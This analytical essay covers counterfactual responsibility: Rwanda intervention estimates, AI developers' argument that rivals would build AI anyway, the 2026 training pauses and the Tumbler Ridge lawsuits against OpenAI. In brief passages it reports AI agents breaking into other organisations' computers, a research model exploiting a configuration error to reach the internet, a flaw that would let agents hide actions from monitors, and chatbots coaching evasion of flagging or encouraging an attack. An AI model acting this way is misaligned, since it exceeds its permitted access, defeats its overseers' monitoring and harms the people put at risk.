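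Feil's scenario does less well at changing as little history as possible. On 7 April Rwandan soldiers murdered ten Belgian peacekeepers, and Belgium withdrew the rest of its contingent, which was the best equipped in the force. The United States had lost 18 soldiers in Somalia six months earlier and did not want another African mission. On 21 April the Security Council voted to reduce the peacekeepers to about 270. For 5,000 troops to arrive in time, several governments would have had to reverse what they were doing within days. The scenario therefore shows what soldiers could have done if governments had sent them. That is enough to blame the governments, but not to conclude that the UN could have found the troops.

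### Kuperman's estimates

The political scientist Alan Kuperman reached a much lower estimate in *Rwanda in Retrospect* (2000) and in a book the following year. He asked what the United States could have achieved if it had sent troops as soon as its president could have known that a nationwide genocide was under way, which he put at about 20 April. He estimated that the killers had murdered about 250,000 Tutsi by then, half of the eventual total.

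Kuperman then calculated how long it would take to fly in troops and vehicles, and compared this with the speed of the killing. He considered three kinds of intervention:

| Intervention | Tutsi lives saved, on Kuperman's estimate | Share of about 500,000 Tutsi deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A large force of about 13,500 troops | 125,000 | 25 per cent |
| A smaller force of about 6,000 troops | 100,000 | 20 per cent |
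| Air power, with few or no troops in Rwanda | 75,000 | 15 per cent |

On these figures, no realistic intervention would have stopped the genocide, but even the smallest would have saved many thousands of people. The figures are therefore little excuse for a government that did nothing.

Feil and Kuperman differ mainly on when the troops set out. Feil's force could begin arriving on 7 April, and Kuperman's could not leave until about two weeks later. Kuperman thought that reinforcing the peacekeepers months before the genocide, as Belgium had wanted, might have prevented it. So whether 5,000 troops would have been enough depends first on what governments knew in early April, which we can partly establish from the historical record. This is the same kind of disagreement as the one over what TEPCO should have known in 2008.

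Alison Des Forges, a historian of Rwanda who worked for Human Rights Watch, disputed Kuperman's date, arguing that Western officials had good evidence of what was happening well before 20 April. She also thought he misunderstood how the genocide worked. She argued that the killers depended on direction from the authorities, so outsiders would not have needed to put soldiers in every village, and firm action against the leaders in Kigali might have stopped many killings elsewhere.

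Des Forges's second argument has implications that can be checked, as Tetlock and Belkin recommend. If the killing depended on orders from above, it should have started late where officials resisted. It did in the southern prefecture of Butare, where the prefect, a Tutsi, kept violence fairly low for nearly two weeks. The government dismissed him, its interim president made a speech there on 19 April urging people to "work", and mass killing followed. This supports her account of how the massacres began, but it is weaker evidence that foreign troops in Kigali could have stopped them once militias all over the country were killing.

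Events in Kigali also give some evidence of what peacekeepers could do. About 2,000 people took refuge at a technical school guarded by around 90 Belgian peacekeepers. Militiamen waited outside but did not attack while the Belgians were there. On 11 April the Belgians left to help evacuate foreigners, and the militia and Rwandan soldiers killed most of the people who had taken refuge there. Dallaire's remaining troops sheltered thousands more at a stadium and other sites in the capital.

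These cases make it very likely that more soldiers in Kigali would have saved more people. They are weaker evidence that 5,000 could have ended the genocide. The militiamen at the school could wait for the Belgians to leave, and might have fought a force that had come to stay. A peacekeeping force may also fail to deter a better armed enemy, as a Dutch battalion did at Srebrenica the following year.

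Kuperman's calculation is easier to check than either of these claims, because he divided the problem into parts. Other researchers can compare his airlift with real ones, such as the evacuation in which several hundred French and Belgian soldiers reached Kigali within days of the first killings. They can also revise his timetable of the massacres as better evidence appears. But to estimate the lives saved, he had to guess how the killers would respond once troops were on the way. They might have killed faster, and no record from the period can show whether they would have.

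### From experiments to the choices of a few people

The claims above form a rough order, from the most testable to the least:

| Kind of claim | What one can check | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A precaution prevents a certain share of harms | The results of an experiment | That other cases resemble those in the experiment |
| The missing precaution caused the harm in one particular case | The upper and lower bounds from the same experiment | That the precaution never does harm, if one wants a single number |
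| A physical event would not have happened | Whether the model reproduces other events of that kind | That the model is right about conditions nobody has observed |
| An epidemic would have killed fewer people | The fit to past data, and predictions about places that chose differently | How people would have behaved |
| A government or a militia would have acted differently | Separate steps, and how similar people behaved elsewhere | How these people would have responded this time |

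The order is not strict. We may learn more about one heatwave from a good climate model than about one dam from a small, badly run experiment. Within each row, the direction of an effect is also easier to establish than its size. The claims that an earlier lockdown would have saved some lives and that more troops in Kigali would have saved some Tutsi are both much better supported than any particular number.

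The cases that reached court often combine claims from different rows. Engineers could calculate how far opening the gates at Edenville would have lowered the lake. The chance that the men in the Dutch compound at Srebrenica would have survived belongs in the last row because it depended on what a few Serb commanders would have decided. The seawall at Fukushima belongs in two rows because engineers can simulate how much of the 2011 tsunami a given wall would have kept out, but not which wall TEPCO would have built if the minister had given the order.

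## AI developers who say that others would have built it

Several companies that build advanced AI say that it could cause a catastrophe. When critics ask why they build it anyway, they often answer that other companies would keep building it if they stopped. This is the replaceability argument, which holds that an act made no difference because someone else would have done the same. The argument depends on a counterfactual about what a few people would choose, which is the hardest kind to test.

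The simplest form of the argument is that stopping would achieve nothing. AI developers tend to make the stronger claim that stopping would make things worse, because less careful companies would take the lead.

### Anthropic's policy on pausing

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) states that claim most clearly. It is the voluntary policy that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses to manage catastrophic risks. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risks from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, and to holding models back until it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped these commitments. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose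 their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

The policy still contains some promises to delay, which apply to "highly capable" models. For now, that means models that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
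| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers the case the replaceability argument is about, in which a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic promises no delay in that case, although it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, according to the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026).

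The policy does make the argument easier to examine. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it did to press for regulation. Its board and a separate trust that oversees the company must also approve the decision.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

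The blogger thezvi complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was no longer committed to holding back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first. This is slightly too strong, because the company still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do. Someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change answered such complaints in advance in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and pointed out that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the post also accepted that many people had understood the policy as a binding promise to pause even if other developers did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

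### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in late 2025 to help design the character of Claude. He explained why in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thinks the technology that Anthropic and its competitors are building has at least a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that the medical and economic benefits don't justify it. In his view, the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else may build it otherwise. He warns that people can misuse even this justification, for example because they want to be involved.

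Carlsmith nevertheless thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm. An AI company can study the most advanced models, publish evidence of danger and support regulation with more authority than an outsider. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he points out that one also has to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead, which makes the comparison much less certain.

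His own decision depends only partly on that comparison. He thinks it can be right to work inside a harmful organisation if one's work there does enough good, and he believes he is well suited to this job, though he doesn't claim that someone worse would have taken it.

One reader replied that the post read like a complete case for *not* working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith's answers were much weaker than the objections he had listed. Another thought he had simply weighed them differently. The first reader also complained that he had ignored the option of opposing the company from outside, for example by campaigning for a treaty. This is not quite fair, because Carlsmith discusses the view that outsiders are better placed to restrain AI development, and answers that people inside a company can help too. But he does not show that he personally would do more for a treaty from inside.

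In the comments on another copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader also asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking shares in Anthropic. The reader objected that someone who helps to evaluate Claude should not stand to lose a fortune if he decides that further training is unsafe. Carlsmith had written that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and to see the shares fall, but he accepted that some risk of bias remained.

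The most useful question came from a reader who asked when Anthropic should drop out of the race. Carlsmith had written that such a time might come, and that the company could then turn to advocacy or to safety research that it shared freely. He wished he were more confident that it would do so. But he didn't say how to recognise when that time had come. Without a stopping point, the replaceability argument can justify almost anything as long as one careless rival remains.

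### The chemist and the weapons laboratory

Philosophers discussed this argument long before anyone applied it to AI. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist in poor health who needs work to support his family. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague replies that the research will go on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man with no scruples who would pursue the research with more zeal.

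If only the results matter, George should take the job. Williams doubted this, because he thought it made George responsible for what the other man would do in the same way as for what he does himself. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments he has built his life around. Williams argued that a theory is an attack on George's integrity if it requires him to drop that commitment whenever other people's plans make this the best option.

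Williams's objection is a good reason for an engineer to turn down a job. It helps less in judging a company, because a company does not have a life built around its convictions. Williams also accepted that results sometimes decide what a person should do. In his companion example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot. Someone who believes that her work at an AI company will save many lives could say that her position is more like Jim's.

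Jonathan Glover gave more weight to results than Williams did. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he asked whether the result would be the same if someone refused. A scientist who refuses a weapons job may encourage others to refuse, and one who accepts may make the work look respectable. Glover was also wary of people who would refuse to take part in wrongdoing however much others suffered as a result. He thought the argument fails mainly when the result would not in fact be the same, whereas Williams thought it could fail even if the result would be the same.

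Glover also addressed the excuse that one's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred villagers are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans when a hundred bandits arrive. If each bandit took one bowl, each would clearly have harmed somebody. Instead, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, yet they all go hungry. Glover answered that each bandit has done a hundredth of the harm to each villager, and that this share still counts.

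### Five firms and a 10 per cent risk

Invented figures can illustrate the difference between a small effect and no effect. Suppose five firms are building dangerous AI and together create a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If one firm leaves, most of its customers, staff and computer chips go to the other four.

| Firms still building | Risk of catastrophe | Reduction when the latest firm left |
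|---|---|---|
| Five | 10% | |
| Four | 9.8% | 0.2 points |
| Three | 9.4% | 0.4 points |
| Two | 8.5% | 0.9 points |
| One | 6% | 2.5 points |
| None | 0% | 6 points |

Each of the five can truthfully say that leaving by itself would lower the risk by only 0.2 points. Those five effects add up to 1 point, but if all five left together, the risk would fall by 10 points.

Even a difference of 0.2 percentage points in risk may matter a great deal. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that difference equals 16 million deaths on average. A firm that wants to stay therefore has to show either that staying does enough good to outweigh the added risk, or that leaving would not lower the risk at all.

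Suppose that the catastrophe happens, and that no firm could have caused it by leaving. The probability of necessity for each firm is 0.2 divided by 10, or 2 per cent. On van Inwagen's principle, each firm is then very probably not responsible for the catastrophe, and since this is true of all five, perhaps nobody is. Braham and van Hees would hold responsible any firm that contributed, unless leaving was more than anyone could reasonably demand. A firm with rich investors would find it hard to argue that leaving was too much to demand.

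On the view that people can be responsible for what would have happened anyway, a developer's responsibility depends on how the catastrophe came about. If one firm's system did the damage, its rivals' unfinished systems are like the device in Sam's brain that never switched on. Fischer and Ravizza's test excludes them, so the firm cannot excuse itself by saying that a rival would soon have finished a similar system. If the firms did the damage together, perhaps by hurrying each other into skipping tests, each may be a cause under the NESS test. On Parfit's view, they may have acted wrongly as a group. Kutz's main principle applies to them less easily, because rivals do not share a project.

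If liability is proportional to the lost chance, each of the five firms owes 2 per cent of the loss. On a loss of £100 billion, they would pay £2 billion each and leave £90 billion unpaid, although in this example they created the whole risk. The market-share rule from the DES case is much better, because five firms of equal size would pay £20 billion each, covering the whole loss.

On the fourth view, the argument from combined efforts in *Bosnia v. Serbia* fits the five firms well, but it doesn't show that each firm has a duty to leave. When leaving alone achieves 0.2 points and leaving together achieves 10, each firm's more obvious duty is to seek an agreement with the others and be ready to keep it.

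Carlsmith considers a related argument, that Anthropic should follow the policy it wants every company in the race to follow. He rejects it because some competitors seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does. But in the example, if one firm refuses to stop and the other four leave together, the risk still falls from 10 to 6 per cent. The refusal of one firm defeats the argument only if that firm would be nearly as dangerous alone as all five are together. The example's figures are invented, and with different ones it might be.

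Developers who make the bolder claim would say that the first row of reductions has the wrong sign. Suppose the most careful firm's departure would *raise* the risk to 10.3 per cent. That firm should then stay as long as the others do, but it still has just as much reason to want all five to stop. Each of the five may also believe that it is the most careful, in which case at least four are wrong.

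### Whether rivals would have built it

Developers can point to evidence that rivals are close behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into an index of how capable language models are. In 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. From February 2024 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

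These figures are for individual models, and a company can overtake its own model. In Epoch's table of record-setting reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering), OpenAI's o1-mini came first in September 2024, and OpenAI's o1 overtook it in December. Google took the record at the end of March 2025. OpenAI therefore held the record for more than six months, although neither of its models held it that long.

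The larger problem is that the rivals in these figures could see what the leader had done. Once a company sells a new kind of model, its competitors know that the method works and that customers will pay for it. They can read what the company publishes, hire people who worked on the model and train their own models on its answers. Investors also have a reason to fund these efforts. A seven-week gap therefore measures how soon someone overtakes a leader that has released its model, not how long the same rivals would have taken if the leader had never published or sold anything.

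The figures would be the same whether several companies were working independently on the same idea and the leader happened to finish first, or the rivals changed direction when they saw the leader's product. Removing the leader would delay progress by weeks in the first case and perhaps by years in the second. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the rivals were working on before the release, including how many people and chips they had assigned to it. Companies rarely publish this information.

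The replaceability argument is therefore more convincing for a firm that joins a crowded field than for one that starts it. GPT-4 kept its lead for a year even though anybody could use it, which suggests that OpenAI was harder to replace in 2023 than the typical leader has been since. A company that helped to create the competition also cannot treat it as having arisen independently when explaining why it has to continue developing AI.

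### The pauses of 2026

A pause by a leading company might seem to provide the missing experiment. Leading companies paused some of their training in 2026, after AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computers. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

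OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

OpenAI's pause did not stop its rivals from releasing models. Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that the model came out on 22 September, and 9to5Google published *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) on 30 September. We can learn very little from these releases about whether the rivals sped up because of the pause, since a company that releases a model two days after a competitor pauses must have nearly finished it beforehand.

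The pauses were also too short to test the argument. Eleven days is less than a quarter of the time the median model stays at the top of Epoch's index. Everyone could expect OpenAI to come back, so rivals had little reason to change their plans, and few customers or employees had reason to leave. Nobody has yet observed what happens when a leading company stops for a year.

Two leading companies slowed down in the same summer, though no agreement or law required them to. This counts against a cruder claim that developers sometimes make, that competition leaves them unable to stop at all. Both companies slowed down because of failures in their own security, and a slowdown for that reason is perhaps easier to explain to investors than a pause over a catastrophe that has not happened.

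### What one company can change

Even if rivals would eventually have built the same system, a company may have changed when it appeared. If a dangerous system arrives a year later, researchers have another year to study weaker ones. Epoch's figures suggest that if the leading company had held back a model and its rivals had carried on unaffected, the world would typically have waited at least seven weeks for something better. The wait would have been longer if the rivals depended on the leader. Seven weeks is short, but the leader may face the same choice with every new model.

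A company can also build the system with better safeguards and accept the burden they add, whether or not its competitors do. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that since October OpenAI has trained its most advanced models without any connection to the live internet, using stored copies of web pages. Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* gives OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring it introduced in August adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use.

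Such measures can also fall short for reasons unrelated to rivals. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes. If agents had used that flaw to do serious damage, OpenAI could not have excused itself by saying that another company would have built similar agents.

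Companies also influence each other. In September 2026 Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, pledged to match him, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Pledges are easy to make, but Altman's was a direct response to a competitor's. Influence can also discourage promises, and thezvi asked why any other company should promise to pause if Anthropic could not.

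The bolder form of the argument faces a difficulty because Anthropic justifies staying in the race partly by the example it sets and the policies it can promote. If its example is powerful enough to justify building dangerous systems, then stopping and explaining why might also change what others do. A company might lose most of its influence when it leaves, but Anthropic would have to argue for this, and cannot assume that its rivals would carry on as before.

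### The case against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that nobody should race to build AGI, even out of self-interest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. By racing, they mean acting mainly to reach AGI before others. They write chiefly about states, but much of their argument also applies to companies.

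Supporters of racing believe that whoever builds AGI first may be able to dominate everyone else. This makes the choice a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give each outcome a value for one of the two sides, and then revise the values:

| Outcome | Value according to supporters of racing | Revised value |
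|---|---|---|
| Only this side races | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the other side races | 0 | 0 |

They assign a lower value to a race for both sides because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including a loss of control over AI and a nuclear war. Haste also undermines safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more powerful one replaces it. The value they assign to winning is also lower because a small lead may not bring domination, and rivals could steal the winner's model or sabotage its data centres.

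Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. On the revised values, however, a side that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and it does better if the other side is racing. Their case therefore depends mostly on their other arguments, that cooperation has further benefits and that holding back makes the other side less likely to race.

Let p be the chance that the other side races if this side does, and q the chance that it races if this side holds back. Racing is worth 3 − 2p on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3q, so holding back is better if q is less than two-thirds of p. For example, if racing would certainly lead the other side to race, holding back is better as long as the chance that the other side races anyway is less than two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose the values only to rank the outcomes, so the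 exact threshold means little.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about an opponent who is certain to race, because they think no opponent is certain to. The strongest reply is that an AI company has several opponents. Suppose there are four, and each has a 70 per cent chance of holding back if this company does. If they decide independently, there is only a 24 per cent chance that all four hold back, and so a 76 per cent chance that at least one carries on, although none was certain to. States can try to prevent this with an agreement that they inspect and enforce, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recommend, but a company cannot inspect or punish its rivals.

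This is a good reply to the demand that one company stop by itself. It is weaker if the companies watch each other, because one company's restraint may then make it easier for another to hold back. It also justifies less than developers sometimes assume. A company can keep building AI because its rivals will not stop, and still release models later, spend more on safeguards and give up some of its lead. On Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, such a company is not racing. The reply may excuse a company for staying in business, but the company would need a separate justification for skipping tests to stay ahead.

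## AI harms in which avoidability is already disputed

The plaintiffs in 41 lawsuits before a California judge say OpenAI could have prevented a school shooting in Canada. No court has had to decide whether an AI company should have stayed out of the race to develop AI.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) gives a toll of eight, excluding the attacker. Early reports counted 25 people injured, but Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* gives a later figure of 27.

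In June 2025, eight months before the shooting, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which relied on The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI closed the account but did not call the police. She opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after the shooting.

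Within two weeks, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said it looked very much as if OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the tragedy (Infostart's *A kanadai hatóságok szerint az iskolai lövöldözést az OpenAI megakadályozhatta volna* (2026)). OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not reporting the account. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. Apologising for not reporting the account is not an admission that a report would have saved anyone.

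### What the claimants say OpenAI should have done

Seven victims' families sued in April 2026, and thirty people who were at the school sued in September. British Columbia and the local school board later filed a claim for public money, including the cost of a new school. The plaintiffs mainly allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but company leaders overruled them to protect its image. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that public relations or politics played any part, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

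The claimants are really proposing several alternatives, and each needs different evidence:

| Alternative | What the claimants have to show about its effect | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the police in June 2025 | The police would have done something that still mattered eight months later | The account did not meet its threshold, and it had no legal duty to report |
| Keep her from coming back after the ban | She would not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT | It did not know about the second account |
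| Build a chatbot that refuses or discourages violent conversations | Different answers would have changed what she did | ChatGPT is not a "product", and she was using it much less by the end |

The last two positions in the table matter because of what happened after the ban. Mother Jones reported, according to Global News, that ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. If so, closing the account may have done little except make OpenAI lose track of her. However, OpenAI's lawyers say that from November 2025 her use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three, and that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The province puts the full history at more than 29,000 messages, so the two sides seem to be counting differently.

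In the latest ruling, on 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to seal the chat logs, apart from limited redactions of material such as advice on making weapons. She wrote that a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. Corley did not decide whether OpenAI had a duty to report the user or whether a report would have helped.

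It is not yet settled which country's courts will answer those questions. OpenAI wants the cases heard in British Columbia, and Corley was due to consider this on 17 December. According to Capriel (2026), in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, the province wants its suit to stay in California, where the chat logs and the company's internal records are.

### A credible and imminent risk

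OpenAI set its own threshold for calling the police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Under Canadian privacy law, companies "may" tell the authorities about a risk of significant harm but are not required to (Global News' *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*).

OpenAI may well have applied its rule correctly, because the attack was eight months away and the conversations that led to the ban reportedly concerned a famous shopping mall. But "imminent" is an odd requirement for a warning, because the nearer an attack is, the less time the police have to prevent it. Canadian police can get a warrant to take someone's guns if a justice accepts that it isn't safe for that person to have them, without showing that an attack is about to happen. OpenAI therefore required stronger evidence of urgency to warn the police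 than the police would have needed to get that warrant.

A better argument for requiring a credible threat is that many people write about violence without meaning to hurt anyone, and an unnecessary police visit can be frightening or worse. OpenAI said it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress such visits cause, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*. A court would therefore want to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025. Reporting them all would have been easy if there were five, but if there were 50,000, this account stands out mainly because of hindsight bias.

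Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, defended the decision in November 2026 at the Southport Inquiry, a British public inquiry set up after a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in 2024. He testified that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning. He also said that its referral process had improved and that it had made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, and its report wrongly dates the shooting to January, so its details should be treated with some caution.

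The inquiry also considered a list of more than 30 attacks, with over 70 deaths, in which the attackers had allegedly used AI. Some of the attackers could have found the same information with a search engine, so some of these deaths might have happened even if chatbots did not exist. Fishman replied that the number was unsurprising because ChatGPT is the most widely used chatbot. This explains why ChatGPT appears often on the list, but not whether safer answers would have prevented any of the attacks.

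### What a report to the police would probably have changed

Police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. OpenAI can argue that one more warning would have made little difference to officers already worried enough to take guns away. The families can argue that officers who knew this history would have taken a report about gun violence very seriously. The families' argument seems stronger, because a description of shooting people would have been new to the police and might have changed how they saw her mental health and the guns that had been in her home.

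Even so, four things had to go right after the telephone call. Suppose there was a 90 per cent chance that the RCMP would have identified and visited her, a 70 per cent chance that the visit would have led them to remove guns or get her into treatment, a 70 per cent chance that this would still have been effective in February, and a 70 per cent chance that she would not then have found another way to carry out an attack. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all four succeeding is only about 31 per cent. Raising each of the last three figures to 85 per cent makes it about 55 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody has evidence good enough to choose between the two sets, but the families would probably lose with the first and win with the second.

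Courts can more easily decide whether a warning would have prevented harm when the victim was the person who should have received it. In 1998 an Ontario judge held the Toronto police liable for not warning women in one neighbourhood about a serial rapist. The claimant could testify about what she would have done if she had known, and the judge accepted that her precautions would probably have prevented the attack. At Tumbler Ridge nobody could have warned the school specifically, and police officers with many other calls would have had to decide what to do.

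The best evidence may come from the more than 200 referrals OpenAI made to police in 2026. Researchers could check how often police visited the person, removed weapons, or did nothing. This evidence would still be imperfect, because police who remember Tumbler Ridge probably respond more strongly to a warning from OpenAI than they would have in June 2025.

Based on what is public so far, a report would have had a substantial chance of preventing the shooting, but it is hard to be confident that the chance was above one half. OpenAI therefore gave up a real prospect of saving eight people, though a court that does not compensate for lost chances may not award damages.

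### The attacker's own decision

Claimants in California and British Columbia usually have to satisfy the but-for test. California judges ask juries whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm, but conduct that fails the but-for test generally doesn't count as one.

OpenAI can also point out that it did not shoot anyone. Lawyers often treat a freely committed crime as an intervening act that breaks the chain of causation between earlier carelessness and the harm. But the crime does not break the chain if the risk of such a crime is the reason the earlier conduct was careless. For example, a guard who leaves a prison unlocked cannot excuse himself by saying that the prisoners chose to escape.

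The dispute about the attacker's choice therefore becomes one about whether OpenAI had a duty to protect other people from her. The claimants rely on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The Supreme Court of California held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the person a dangerous patient threatens. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. A later California statute limits therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, which may be why OpenAI's lawyers stress that the attacker never mentioned the school.

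The facts of *Tarasoff* help the families less than its rule does. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go because he seemed rational. He killed the woman about two months later. The judges in 1976 decided only that her parents' claim could go ahead, so they did not have to decide whether warning her would have prevented her death. But the case shows how a report to the police can fail even when the threat is specific.

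British Columbia's complaint also makes claims that depend less on *Tarasoff*. One is that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly. Sharma (2026) writes in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, a blog post researched with the help of a competitor's chatbot, that the open question for this claim is whether the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI's promise.

The province also claims that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting. This might seem to avoid the question of whether the shooting would have happened without OpenAI, since people can be guilty of encouraging a crime that would have happened anyway. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that a few approving words can be enough in English criminal law. He discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot in 2021 that he meant to kill the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise", and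 police later arrested him with a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he acted. Krook thinks a human who had said the same things would probably have been guilty as an accessory.

But an accessory has to intend to help, and the law does not recognize intent in a chatbot. The province would have to show that people at OpenAI knew what they were assisting, and their known reaction to her conversations was to ban her. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim, holding that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack merely because they knew that the group behind it used their services. This looks like the weakest of the province's claims, though the logs from the second account could change that.

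### A reasonable alternative design

The claim that ChatGPT was badly designed raises the separate question of whether a safer design was reasonably available. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many state courts follow, a design is defective if a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced the foreseeable risks and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. A claimant who says that a saw should have had a guard must show that a guard was practical and would have prevented or reduced her injury. As with Mark Grady's untaken precautions, she must identify a particular alternative.

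For a chatbot, the alternative might be a version that stops discussing shootings with someone who seems to intend one. Some evidence that this was feasible came up at the Southport Inquiry. The think tank Tech Against Terrorism reported that ChatGPT refused only 48 per cent of requests for information about launching terrorist attacks, while other AI models refused 80 per cent. If competitors can refuse more often, OpenAI can hardly say that doing so is impossible. But those were requests for information about terrorism, and a model that refuses them may still respond badly to months of conversation with a troubled teenager. A stricter model would also turn away some novelists, students and people who need to talk about frightening thoughts, and a court would have to count this against it.

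California makes things easier for claimants than the restatement does. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), claimants there have been able to win by showing either that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. If they show the second, the company has to prove that the benefits of the design outweighed its risks. Claimants in a different case against OpenAI, described by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), took the first approach, arguing that the company had designed its GPT-4o model to hold users' attention at the expense of safety.

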